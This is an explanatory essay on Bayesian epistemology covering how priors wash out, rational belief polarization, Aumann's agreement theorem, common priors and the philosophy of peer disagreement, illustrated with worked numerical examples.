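Both people multiply their odds by this number, and both end up more than 99% confident that the coin is weighted. Bayesians call this the washing out of priors. The table shows how it happens if 70% of the tosses continue to land heads, and adds a third person who starts at one in a million:

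| Tosses | Likelihood ratio | Started at 0.9 | Started at 0.1 | Started at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.000002 |
| 50 | 61 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.00006 |
| 100 | 3,700 | 0.99997 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 14 million | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.93 |

The person who started at 0.9 always has odds 81 times as high as the person who started at 0.1, because the evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor. This difference stops mattering once both odds are very high, because both probabilities are then close to 1.

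This kind of agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone is right. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, all three people will eventually become almost certain that the figure is 70%, because that is the better of the two possibilities they considered.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. Two people with different priors observe the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes's rule. If neither assigns zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each should be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close.

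The condition is stricter than it looks because it covers claims about the whole endless stream. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it is weighted to land heads 70% of the time. Both think that any particular run of 100 tosses is possible. But no number of tosses will make them agree, because each is certain that the share of heads will settle at a different value.

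Even when the condition holds, convergence can be slow. QuantEcon simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic starts by giving heads a probability of 1/9, and an optimist starts at 8/9. After 600 tosses they nearly agree about the next toss, giving heads probabilities of 63.5% and 64.7%. But they still disagree about whether heads will come up more than 64.1% of the time in the long run. The sceptic gives this a probability of about 38%, and the optimist about 62%. This 24-point gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so it would take about 340,000 tosses to bring it down to one percentage point.

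The usual objection to relying on these results is that convergence may come too late to matter. For any fixed amount of data, some people will have started so far apart that they still disagree, like the person in the last column of the table after 100 tosses. Historians studying Truman's motives in the summer of 1945 can't repeat the events to get more evidence. They have one archive, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is large enough to bring them to agreement.

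The theorem also covers only predictions about the data. It doesn't follow that people will agree about a hypothesis that the data never settle.

### Evidence that drives people apart

The people tossing the coin agreed about the likelihoods, meaning how often each kind of coin lands heads. When people disagree about likelihoods, sharing evidence can lead them to different opinions even if they started with the same one.

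Suppose two people are both 50% confident that a minister took a bribe, and then a newspaper reports that he did. One of them thinks the report had a probability of 0.8 if he took it and 0.2 if he didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and her credence rises to 0.8. The other thinks the paper's owner mostly attacks honest ministers. He puts the two probabilities at 0.3 and 0.6, so his ratio is 1/2 and his credence falls to 0.33. If the paper prints five such reports, and both people treat them as independent, their credences end at 0.999 and 0.03.

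Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either of them reasoning badly, as Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at a chess game that Smith and Jones have left unfinished, and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones has them, so he concludes that Jones is.

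To put numbers on this, suppose Alice and Bob agree that the better player will be ahead 80% of the time, and each is 90% confident about who is playing white. For Alice, the probability that white is ahead is

- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if Smith is better
- 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 if Jones is better

If she started at 50%, she is now 74% confident that Smith is better, and Bob is 74% confident that Jones is. Their likelihoods differ only because their priors differ on a side question, which they could settle by asking either player.

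Jern and colleagues find that two people who agree about how the variables are connected can move their beliefs in opposite directions only if something besides the hypothesis affects the data. In the chess game, this other factor is who has the white pieces. They also simulated three simple arrangements of this kind with randomly chosen probabilities. The two simulated people's beliefs moved further apart in 5% to 12% of trials, so the effect doesn't depend on carefully chosen probabilities.

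One example concerns the students who read one study on each side of the death penalty debate and then reported stronger opinions. Suppose researchers tend to find what they expect, so that a study has a 90% chance of getting the right answer if most experts already accept it, but only a 50% chance if most experts are wrong. Two studies that disagree are then evidence that most experts are wrong.

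Now suppose Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and 80% confident that most experts think it doesn't. Bob has the opposite opinion on both questions. Alice thinks that if the experts are wrong, the death penalty probably works, while Bob thinks that if they are wrong, it probably doesn't. After they read the two studies, Alice's confidence in deterrence should rise from 80% to 88%, and Bob's should fall from 20% to 12%.

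More studies wouldn't necessarily help. On these numbers, if the results continued to split evenly, Alice would approach 94% and Bob 6%. They would make the same predictions about future studies, as Blackwell and Dubins proved, but they would never agree about the death penalty. A survey of the experts, however, would show them both who was right.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students actually reasoned like this, only that the experiment can't rule it out. To test whether people ever do, they invented a case in which nobody had a favourite answer. A patient has one of four diseases, two of them "allozedic" and two "hypozedic". A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. One test result says L1 and another says Y1. Two doctors who expected different diseases should respond as follows:

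| Disease | Dr A before | Dr A after | Dr B before | Dr B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (allozedic) | 5% | 9.5% | 40% | 75.7% |
| L2 (allozedic) | 30% | 8.1% | 25% | 6.8% |
| Y2 (hypozedic) | 25% | 6.8% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Y1 (hypozedic) | 40% | 75.7% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Either allozedic disease | 35% | 17.6% | 65% | 82.4% |

The two results can't both be correct, so each doctor dismisses the one they find more surprising. Unlike Alice and Bob, these doctors would come to agree if they ordered more tests. If the patient had L2, and seven of the next ten tests indicated L2 while one indicated each of the other three diseases, both doctors would be more than 99.9% confident of that diagnosis.

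In the experiment, 417 people saw a chart of how common each disease was and then two conflicting results. Some also had to say which result was more likely to be accurate. Of these, 43% became more confident when they should have under Bayes's rule, compared with 22% of a control group whose confidence should have stayed the same. But among people who didn't have to choose, the most common response was to become less confident, even when they should have become more confident. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 Americans and got a similar pattern. On average, their participants' confidence rose no more than the control group's. At least in this artificial case, people polarised less than Bayes's rule requires.

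*Rational Polarization* raises a good objection to using such models to defend real polarisation, which is that people can often predict which way their opinions will move. Someone who joins a group of like-minded activists may know that she will become more convinced. Standard Bayesian models don't allow this, because they require a person's present credence to equal the average of the rational credences she might have later. White's student choosing a graduate school faced the same difficulty.

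So the models can explain why two people's opinions diverge after a particular surprising result, but not why both people could predict that divergence. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* tries to allow for predictable polarisation by dropping the assumption that people with rational credences can always be certain that those credences are rational. Dropping this assumption may be right, since people are often unsure how well they have judged their evidence, but it means giving up part of the standard theory.

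### Why people with the same prior can't agree to disagree

Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors and the same data, while Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered people with the same prior and different data. He proved that if two people have the same prior and their present credences in some event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on.

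Suppose someone rolls a die, and Ruth and Ivan want to know whether it landed on 1 or 4. Ruth learns only whether the number was in the range 1–3 or 4–6. Ivan learns only whether it was in the range 1–4 or 5–6. Each knows what sort of thing the other has learned. The die has in fact landed on 2, and they take turns to announce their credences:

1. Ruth says 1/3. She would have said this whichever range she had learned, so Ivan discovers nothing.
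2. Ivan says 1/2, because two of his four remaining numbers are 1 and 4. If he had learned that the number was 5 or 6, he would have said 0. Ruth can tell that it was 4 or lower, but she knew that already.
3. Ruth says 1/3 again. If her range had been 4–6, she would now be certain of a 4. Ivan realises that the number must be 1, 2 or 3.
4. Ivan says 1/3.

After the second step, Ruth and Ivan had heard each other's opinions and still disagreed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Ivan didn't yet know what Ruth thought after hearing him. Learning that she hadn't changed her opinion led him to change his.

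To prove the theorem, let M be the set of possibilities consistent with Ruth and Ivan's common knowledge, which at the end of this conversation is 1, 2 and 3. Ruth's credence in the event must be r whatever she might have learned within M, since otherwise her credence wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of the event given M is an average of these credences, so it is also r. By the same reasoning, if Ivan's credence is i, the probability of the event given M is i. Ruth and Ivan have the same prior, so these two probabilities are equal, and r = i.

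Common knowledge is a demanding condition, but Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe a version of the result that requires only confidence. If both people are at least 95% confident of what both credences are, at least 95% confident that they both have this confidence, and so on, then their credences can differ by at most five percentage points.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that conversations like Ruth and Ivan's always end in agreement if the two people have the same prior and a finite number of things they might have learned. But the conversation can last any number of rounds, with both people repeating the same conflicting opinions until the last round, when they agree.

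They may also agree on a worse answer than they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose two coins are tossed, two people each see a different coin, and both want to know whether the coins match. Each will have a credence of 1/2 that they match, whatever they have seen, and exchanging credences will never change that. If they told each other "heads" or "tails", they would know the answer. According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare, and exchanging exact credences usually works as well as exchanging the evidence. But people seldom have exact credences to exchange, which is a good reason to share the evidence itself.

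An outsider would find it hard to tell whether people in a long argument were following these rules. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation, unless somebody claims to be certain and the other person doesn't immediately agree. For example, two people might both give a probability of 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. So if two people contradict each other for hours, we can't conclude from the exchange alone that either of them is irrational, or that they had different priors.

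### Whether people have a common prior

Aumann's theorem depends on the assumption of a common prior, which economists sometimes call the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. The doctrine holds that people's credences differ only because they have had different information, so without what they had learned, they would all have the same opinions.

People who shared all their evidence might still disagree, because they may have started with different priors. The idea that everyone starts with the same prior is attractive, since different information does explain a great deal of disagreement and it is hard to see what would justify a difference between two people who knew nothing at all. But nobody has ever been in that position. Even newborns learn some things more easily than others, and there is no obvious reason why everyone's dispositions should correspond to the same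 prior.

Bayesians disagree about how much priors may vary. In *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence*, Jon Williamson (2015) gives the example of someone who has no evidence about a football match. Subjective Bayesians would allow her to be strongly convinced that Forest Green Rovers will win, whereas objective Bayesians would say her credence should be near 1/2. But Williamson thinks that even on the objective view, the evidence doesn't always determine a single set of credences.

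If he is right, rational people need not share a common prior. Without one, exchanging opinions may not bring them any closer to agreement. Two people who use Carnap's formula with different degrees of caution will draw different probabilities from the same trials. Telling each other these probabilities won't change either person's opinion, because neither has any hidden information for the other to infer.

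Aumann's theorem therefore can't show that rational people with the same evidence must agree, because it assumes that they have the same priors, and permissivists deny that they must. It is more useful for showing that if two people follow Bayes's rule and have common knowledge that they disagree, they must have different priors.

Different priors also affect how a group should combine its opinions. Jon Williamson recommends pooling the evidence instead of averaging the credences. One member's credence may come from a careful study and another's from blind optimism, and an average gives them equal weight. If every member is confident for no reason that Rovers will win, the average credence will be high too. Pooling the evidence avoids this, though the group still needs a prior to interpret it.

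### Three people and a mystery metal

When people have different information, it isn't obvious whether they also have different priors. In *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2025), Michael Titelbaum, who defended permissivism with Kopec, and three mathematicians ask when differences in a group's credences could be due to information alone. This is possible if there is a single prior that would give each person's present credences once updated on what that person has learned.

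A simple test for two people is whether they would agree if they pooled their information. For a larger group, one might expect testing every pair to be enough.

In their first example, this works. Ada, Ben and Cora (the names are added here) are trying to identify a metal. Ada knows that it is grey, Ben knows that it tarnishes and Cora knows that it is precious. (The chemistry isn't meant to be realistic.) A dash means that the person has ruled a metal out:

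| | Gold | Platinum | Aluminium | Bismuth | Silver | Iron | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | 1/8 | 2/8 | – | 2/8 | 3/8 | – |
| Ben | – | – | – | 3/20 | 4/20 | 6/20 | 7/20 |
| Cora | 1/10 | 2/10 | – | 3/10 | 4/10 | – | – |
| Common prior | 1/27 | 2/27 | 4/27 | 3/27 | 4/27 | 6/27 | 7/27 |

Ada gives silver a probability of 25%, Ben 20% and Cora 40%. But if Ada and Ben pooled what they know, only silver and iron would remain possible, and both would give silver a probability of 40%. The other pairs would agree too. The prior in the last row accounts for all three people's credences, so their disagreement can be due entirely to what they have learned. If all three pooled their information, they would all be certain of silver.

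In the next example, nobody considers silver a possibility, and the credences are different:

| | Gold | Platinum | Aluminium | Bismuth | Iron | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | – | 0.3 | – |
| Ben | – | – | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cora | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 | – | – |

Again, every pair passes the test. Iron is the only possibility that neither Ada nor Ben has ruled out, so if they pooled their information, both would be certain of iron. In the same way, Ben and Cora would be certain of bismuth, and Ada and Cora of platinum.

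But no single prior could have produced all three sets of credences. Ada considers iron 1.5 times as probable as platinum, Ben considers bismuth 1.5 times as probable as iron, and Cora considers platinum 1.5 times as probable as bismuth. Ruling out some metals doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the rest, so a common prior would need all three ratios. That is impossible, because platinum would have to be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, times as probable as itself.

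A fourth person could expose the conflict. Suppose Dan has narrowed the metal down to platinum, iron and bismuth. To agree with Ada and Ben after pooling, he would have to consider iron 1.5 times as probable as platinum, and bismuth 1.5 times as probable as iron. He would then consider bismuth 2.25 times as probable as platinum, whereas Cora considers platinum more probable than bismuth. Whatever credences Dan has, he will fail the test with at least one of the others.

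Biesel and colleagues prove a rule about when testing pairs is enough. The rule uses a drawing with a dot for each person, a line between any two people who have a possibility in common, and a shaded triangle wherever three people all share one. If every loop in the drawing can be filled in with shaded triangles, a group that passes the test in pairs must have a possible common prior. If some loop can't be filled in, some groups with that drawing pass in pairs but have no possible common prior. In the first example, Ada, Ben and Cora all share the possibility of silver, so their triangle is shaded. In the second, no possibility is shared by all three, so the triangle is empty.

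In the second example, the three people's information together rules out every metal, so if they all met, they would discover that at least one of them had made a mistake. If everyone's information is true, it can't rule out the actual metal, so that metal is a possibility they all share as long as everyone gives it some probability. An earlier result of Biesel's shows that testing pairs is enough in such a group. The difference between testing pairs and testing the whole group therefore matters only when somebody has false information or has wrongly dismissed the truth. Real groups often include such people, but their mistakes are a more urgent problem than their priors.

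### When disagreement survives full sharing

If two people pool everything they know, consider the same possibilities, apply Bayes's rule correctly and still disagree, they must have started with different priors, either about the question itself or about a side question such as who has the white pieces.

Bayes's rule takes the priors as given, so it can't be used to determine whether both were rational. Someone who accepts the uniqueness thesis will say that at least one was not, and a permissivist will say that perhaps both were. There can still be a fact about how often Koplik spots accompany measles even if the priors differ.

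In practice it is hard to know when people have shared everything. Falkener, the hospital doctor who had looked into 2,000 mouths, could not have described them all to a colleague, even if every one had affected his judgement. Two doctors who still disagree after exchanging notes may therefore have different information. They may also have made a mistake, or have thought of different possibilities. These explanations are so common that it would be rash to attribute the disagreement to different priors first.

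Agreement is not a reliable sign of a common starting point either. The people with the coin began at 0.9 and 0.1 and both ended above 0.99, and any two people will agree when their combined information leaves only one metal. Asking two people about cases that the evidence leaves open is a better test of whether they interpret evidence in the same way. Before seeing a patient, two doctors could each write down how often they expect the spots in measles and in rubella. If their figures differ, they will know to look up those frequencies.

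## What a peer's contrary reading should do to one's own

Two doctors see the same spots in a child's mouth, and both start out 10% confident that the child has measles. One uses a likelihood ratio of 30 for the spots and becomes 77% confident. The other uses 2.4 and ends at 21%. They have read the same studies and have been right equally often over the years. When they compare notes, each learns that someone just as good at diagnosis disagrees.

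On a conciliatory view, each doctor should move towards the other's opinion. If they give both opinions equal weight, they will meet at about 49%. On a steadfast view, a doctor may sometimes keep her opinion, or most of her confidence in it. Unlike a symptom, the colleague's opinion is higher-order evidence, which bears on what the symptoms show or on how well the doctor has judged them.

### The case for equal weight

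The simplest examples favour conciliation. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly imagines two people with equally good eyesight at the finish of a very close horse race. One thinks horse A won, and the other thinks horse B did. Once they discover that they disagree, neither should be confident about the winner. Similarly, if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, the owner of the first can't reasonably trust it more just because it is hers.

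Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five people at a restaurant who agree to add a 20% tip to the bill and split the total evenly. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often, and tonight neither is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

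Even if two peers each get 99% of bills right and never make the same mistake, each has slightly less than a 50% chance of being right when they disagree.

Richard Feldman thinks the same applies to serious disputes between people who are equally sensible and careful and have reviewed the same information. In a passage that Kelly quotes, he writes that "an honest description of the situation acknowledges its symmetry", and he concludes that both people should suspend judgement.

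Adam Elga adds an argument against favoring one's own view. Suppose that whenever two friends disagree, one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that the other is wrong. After 100 disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and so conclude that she is the better judge. Elga thinks it is absurd that she could discover this without checking any of the answers.

The equal weight view works better with credences than with belief and disbelief. A theist and an atheist could both become agnostics, but an atheist and an agnostic have no obvious compromise. If the agnostic's credence in God is 0.5 and the atheist's is 0.1, they can both move to 0.3. Credences can also reflect how many people hold each view. Two theists at 0.9 and an atheist at 0.1 would meet at about 0.63. If all three became agnostics instead, the atheist's opinion would count for as much as the two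 theists' combined.

### Whether the peer brings new evidence

Averaging makes sense only if the two opinions are based on the same evidence. Suppose two detectives each start at 0.5 on whether a suspect is guilty. One finds a fingerprint that is four times as likely if he is guilty, so her credence rises to 0.8. The other finds a witness whose testimony is also four times as likely if he is guilty, and reaches 0.8 too. If the fingerprint and the testimony are independent, the detectives should multiply the two ratios once they share their evidence, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a credence of about 0.94. Averaging would leave them at 0.8, which takes account of only one of the two findings.

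If both detectives had examined the same fingerprint, multiplying the ratios would count it twice. The detectives should stay at about 0.8, though each might become slightly more confident that she had read the print correctly.

The compromise at 0.3 also depends on the agnostic and the atheist having the same evidence. Perhaps the agnostic has no evidence about God, while the atheist also started at 0.5 and then learned something nine times as likely if there is no God as if there is one. In that case, both should be at 0.1 once they have shared what they know.

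The spectators at the horse race have different evidence, because each has only his own view of the finish. If each is right 80% of the time, one report multiplies the odds by 4 and the other divides them by 4, so the two cancel out. Kelly therefore thinks the race doesn't favour equal weighting over the view that people should follow all their evidence, since both views imply that the spectators should suspend judgement. He says much the same about the thermometers. The restaurant bill is a better test, because both diners can see the same total.

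Kelly had earlier argued that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's disagreement does not by itself tend to undermine her belief. One of his reasons was that treating the disagreement as further evidence risks counting the same evidence twice. If a doctor already has all the facts on which a colleague bases an opinion, that opinion might seem to add nothing to them.

He later gave this up, and he was right to. A second accountant who adds up the same column provides no new figures, but her answer is evidence about whether the first accountant added it correctly. In the same way, a peer's opinion can be a check on someone's reasoning without adding to the evidence they reasoned from.

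### Evidence of evidence

People sometimes defend their side of a disagreement by appealing to something they can't fully share, such as a religious experience or a philosophical intuition. Feldman answers that "evidence of evidence is evidence". A believer may have private evidence, but if she knows that an equally thoughtful atheist has private evidence too, that knowledge is evidence against her belief.

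Branden Fitelson objects that the slogan isn't true in general. In his counterexample, a dealer looks at a card drawn from an ordinary pack, and someone else learns only that it is black. This doubles the probability that the dealer has seen the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26. Seeing the ace of spades would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But learning that the card is black gives no evidence that it is an ace, because 2 of the 26 black cards are aces, the same proportion as in the whole pack.

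The example works because the news makes one piece of evidence for an ace more likely while ruling out others, such as seeing the ace of hearts. A peer's considered opinion is usually more informative, because it reflects everything she has seen. Learning that a fair-minded judge has heard the whole case and is 80% confident of guilt is more informative than learning that a prosecutor has some evidence of guilt, since prosecutors nearly always do.

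Feldman's point therefore holds in a weaker form. Evidence that a person's *total* evidence supports a claim is usually evidence for the claim, at least for someone who doesn't already have that evidence. When two people have shared all their evidence, this principle doesn't help, and the value of the peer's opinion depends on how well she has judged that evidence.

### The total evidence view

Suppose two people have studied the same large body of evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One judges it correctly and arrives at 0.2, while the other badly misreads it and arrives at 0.8. Before they meet, only the second has any reason to change. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5 after they meet, and they should do the same if the evidence had supported 0.8.

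Kelly finds it implausible that the original evidence should stop mattering as soon as two people have formed opinions about it. A credence of 0.5 would be reasonable for an outsider who knew only their opinions, or for the two people themselves if they had forgotten the evidence, but they still have it.

The equal weight view gives an even stranger result when two peers roughly agree but have both misread the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. On the equal weight view, both should settle on 0.8, although neither had good reason to be so confident beforehand and neither has offered the other a better argument. Kelly thinks this makes rational belief too easy to acquire. He adds that if a group should always adopt the average of its members' opinions, a group of one should apparently keep whatever opinion she already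 has, however badly she reached it.

Defenders of equal weight can reply to the last point that their rule only covers what to do when people compare opinions. They could also say that splitting the difference is necessary but not always enough for being reasonable, so two people who misread the evidence would still be unreasonable with a credence of 0.8. Kelly objects that, in the earlier case, both people would then have the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5, yet only one would be reasonable.

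Kelly's own view, the total evidence view, is that people should take account of both the original evidence and their peers' opinions. He thinks this applies even to someone who has judged the evidence correctly. For example, a mathematician might find a genuine proof of a famous conjecture and show it to one respected colleague after another, each of whom independently concludes that it contains a mistake. She should become less certain, even though the proof is sound. If she could reasonably ignore the first colleague, she would be just as confident when she met the second and could ignore him too, and so on through the whole department.

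Kelly compares her to someone who chooses between two job offers while drunk. The choice may be right and the reasoning flawless, but being drunk is a reason to be less confident of having weighed the reasons properly, even though it isn't a reason for or against either job.

There is no general answer to how far the mathematician should move. When many reliable people reach the same conclusion independently, their opinions can outweigh almost any argument. Kelly accepts this even when they have all made the same mistake. That weakens his complaint about the pair who settled on 0.8, since he now seems to disagree with the equal weight view only about how many people it takes to outweigh an argument.

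Peers' opinions count for much less if they aren't independent of one another. As Kelly puts it, the case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. Similarly, philosophers who hold an opinion because their teacher taught it to them add little to the evidence that her opinion provides.

Kelly also thinks that two equally strong, opposed opinions should move people's credence towards 0.5, because a smaller share of their total evidence then favours either side. This reason isn't convincing as it stands, since two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other should normally leave a jury's opinion unchanged. A better reason for moving is that disagreement between people with good judgment suggests the evidence is easy to misread.

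### Judging the peer without the disputed reasoning

The total evidence view implies that the person who judged the evidence correctly should change their opinion less. But each person usually thinks they judged it correctly. The diner who got $43 can't settle the matter by saying, "It's $43, so my friend must be wrong", because her friend can say the same about $45.

Christensen therefore requires people to assess a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. He imagines two weather forecasters with equally good records, one of whom puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. If someone had asked them that morning who would be more likely to be wrong if they disagreed, both would have said that neither would be. They already knew that each would have reasons for their own forecast, so having those reasons in mind now doesn't make either of them more likely to be right.

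The rule still allows people to dismiss some opinions. If a friend insists that her son is the best violinist in his school, a listener can reasonably discount her opinion because parents often overrate their children. That reason doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the boy's playing.

A harder case for Christensen is a friend who calculates that each share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Surely the other diner can ignore this, even if the friend has an excellent record. Kelly thinks his own view explains why, since the total on the bill is such strong evidence against $450 that a peer's opinion can hardly count against it. Christensen thinks the diner can ignore her friend's answer because she has checked her own by a much safer method than mental arithmetic, and has no reason to think that her friend has done so. She is relying on how reliable the two methods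 are, and would have rejected $450 if she had calculated it herself.

Christensen supports this with the example of a lottery in which players add up three numbers on their ticket to see whether they have won. A woman adds up the numbers on her friend's ticket and concludes that it has lost, as she expected, since the odds against winning were a million to one. Her friend does the same sum and announces that the ticket has won. If the friend isn't joking, the woman should become much less confident, even though she started out more certain than most people are about a restaurant bill. High confidence alone therefore doesn't justify dismissing a peer.

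Kelly replies that Christensen's symmetry is only apparent. Someone who *recognises* that the evidence supports a conclusion has better reason to trust her judgement than someone who merely thinks she does. Kelly can therefore also reject Elga's starting point, that a person should be 70% confident of being right whenever she disagrees with a friend. On his view, how confident she should be depends on the evidence in each case and on how well she has judged it.

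He adds that Elga's argument would make it too hard to discover that someone isn't a peer. After one meeting of a seminar, a student may reasonably think that another student is as good a philosopher as she is. During the term they disagree often, and the other student defends his opinions with poor arguments. She could reasonably conclude that he isn't her peer after all, even though all her evidence comes from subjects they disagree about.

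The order in which someone learns the facts can also matter. Elga allows her to deny that an opponent on abortion is a peer if they also disagree about many related moral questions. But if she first learns that they agree about many other moral questions, she may accept her opponent as a peer before discovering the disagreements. It would be odd if she then had to suspend judgement, when she could have kept her opinion had she learned the same facts in reverse order.

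Kelly is right about the seminar, but his reply is less useful to the diners, because a person who has made a mistake in mental arithmetic usually feels that she has simply seen the answer. Kelly himself thinks two people should split the difference if they add ten numbers in their heads, get 5,863 and 5,883, and can't remember the original numbers. If they can go over the sum together, they should do that instead, and then the one who reasoned well can be more confident.

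Christensen's rule works less well when people disagree about almost everything relevant. A Holocaust denier may dispute the documents, the witnesses and the competence of historians. The more he disputes, the less his critics can use to show, independently of the dispute, that he is a poor judge. They can still point to how he handles evidence on other subjects, but it would be strange if they had to rely on that alone. Kelly agrees with Williamson that evidence can be good even if it is unlikely to persuade an opponent.

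### Two costs of conciliation

Conciliation can make a person's credences inconsistent. Christensen's *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity* describes two friends with equally good records on logic problems. One is very confident of three claims and correctly sees that a fourth follows from them. The other denies that it follows. If the first friend is 98% confident of each of the three claims, the laws of probability require her to be at least 94% confident of the fourth. But if she compromises, her confidence in the fourth may drop to about 50% while she stays 98% confident of the other three.

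Christensen accepts this result. He thinks people who know they are fallible may sometimes have to break one ideal of rationality to respect another. This is a real drawback, because the friend could notice the inconsistency and still be unable to remove it without dismissing her peer or doubting three claims that nobody has challenged.

This also helps Christensen answer another of Kelly's arguments. A forecaster's opinion is evidence of rain in much the same way that litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid, so Kelly asks why opinions should outweigh all other evidence. Christensen answers that a new instrument reading rarely gives people a reason to doubt how they judged the earlier readings, whereas a peer's disagreement does.

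The second problem is that conciliation seems to undermine itself. Many well-informed philosophers reject the equal weight view. If a defender who is 90% confident of it meets an equally able critic who is 10% confident, then by the view's own standard she should drop to 50%. Elga has replied that a rule for handling disagreement would be inconsistent if following it meant abandoning it, so the rule should apply to everything except itself. That avoids the inconsistency, but critics can fairly ask for the same exemption for their own favourite principles.

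In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said he was significantly less confident of conciliation than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted it, though he joked that he was probably still a bit more confident than the view allowed. This is perhaps the best answer available to the objection. The objection shows that it may be unreasonable to be sure of conciliation while good philosophers reject it, but conciliation could still be true.

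### How often opponents are peers

These arguments would matter less if people rarely disagreed with peers. King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, thinks they rarely do on most of the questions they care about. For a disagreement to count as one between peers, the two people must really disagree about the same claim, have the same evidence and be equally good at judging it. They must also have good reason to believe all of this.

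King imagines two eminent philosophers who disagree about free will. They read the same books, attend the same conferences and even keep matching records of the hours they have spent on the subject. Hardly anyone does all this, and even these two may have different intuitions about free will. If intuitions are evidence, the two philosophers would then have different evidence.

Loosening the definition to include people who are nearly equal doesn't solve this, because a small difference in evidence can make a large difference to what someone should believe. If Holmes and Mason share every clue except the one that proves the defendant's guilt, which only Holmes has, Holmes needn't suspend judgement when Mason disagrees.

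However, people can't reasonably keep their opinions just because their opponents aren't exact peers. King points out that it is often unclear which side has better evidence or judges it better. If a person has no reason to think she is more likely to be right than her opponent, it is hard to see how she can reasonably remain confident. This worry doesn't depend on the two being exactly equal, so it applies to many more disputes.

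Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, notes that philosophers present their answers to idealised cases as if people should apply them to real disagreements. To do that, people must first judge who their peers are, and they may be biased about this too. Weather forecasters have records they can use to correct these judgments, but philosophers and historians mostly don't, so they have to rely on impressions of how intelligent and careful someone is.

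*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) examines what persuades people in real arguments, which is different from what ought to persuade them. It studies a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters can award a badge to a reply that changes their mind. The data included 3,051 original posts and about 293,000 comments. Language models sorted replies by ten kinds of strategy, such as conceding a point, showing empathy or challenging an assumption.

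Replies that conceded something or showed empathy were more likely to earn a badge. Direct challenges and changes of subject earned badges less often. Replies that relied on logic and evidence were also slightly less likely to earn one, though language models did most of the sorting and may have counted a mere mention of evidence as an argument.

Freeborn and colleagues suggest a "middle path" between conciliatory and steadfast views, in which small concessions help people interpret evidence more similarly. The results fit this, but they don't show that the concessions caused people to change their minds. People may concede more when they already agree about a lot. The forum also attracts people who are willing to be persuaded, and a badge doesn't show that the new opinion is more accurate than the old one.

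Concessions also *should* persuade, because someone who grants a point against her own side shows that she can follow evidence she doesn't like. By Christensen's standard, this is a reason to take her seriously that doesn't depend on who is right about the main question.

### Whether equal weight requires uniqueness

If a peer's disagreement is a reason to change one's mind, this may be because one of the two must have misjudged the evidence. That would connect the equal weight view to the uniqueness thesis.

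Kelly argues that the equal weight view does need uniqueness. Suppose two people with the same evidence have credences of 0.7 and 0.68. Both credences are reasonable, and both people have known this all along. Kelly asks why either of them should change on meeting the other. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.69. Its defenders could avoid this result by denying that both credences can be reasonable, but then they have to accept uniqueness. Kelly thinks uniqueness is false. Even if it is true, it is far from obvious, so a view that depends on it can't be as obvious as the horse race example makes it seem.

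Christensen had relied on uniqueness himself in 2007, at least provisionally. He imagined two doctors choosing between a simple theory of a patient's illness and one that fits the symptoms better. One is 65% confident of the simple theory, and the other is 65% confident of its rival. If the simple theory is true, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen thought the first doctor couldn't prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supported her colleague's opinion equally well. She should either think that her colleague had weighed the evidence wrongly or move towards his opinion. (White's case against permissivism raises a similar worry about arbitrary beliefs.)

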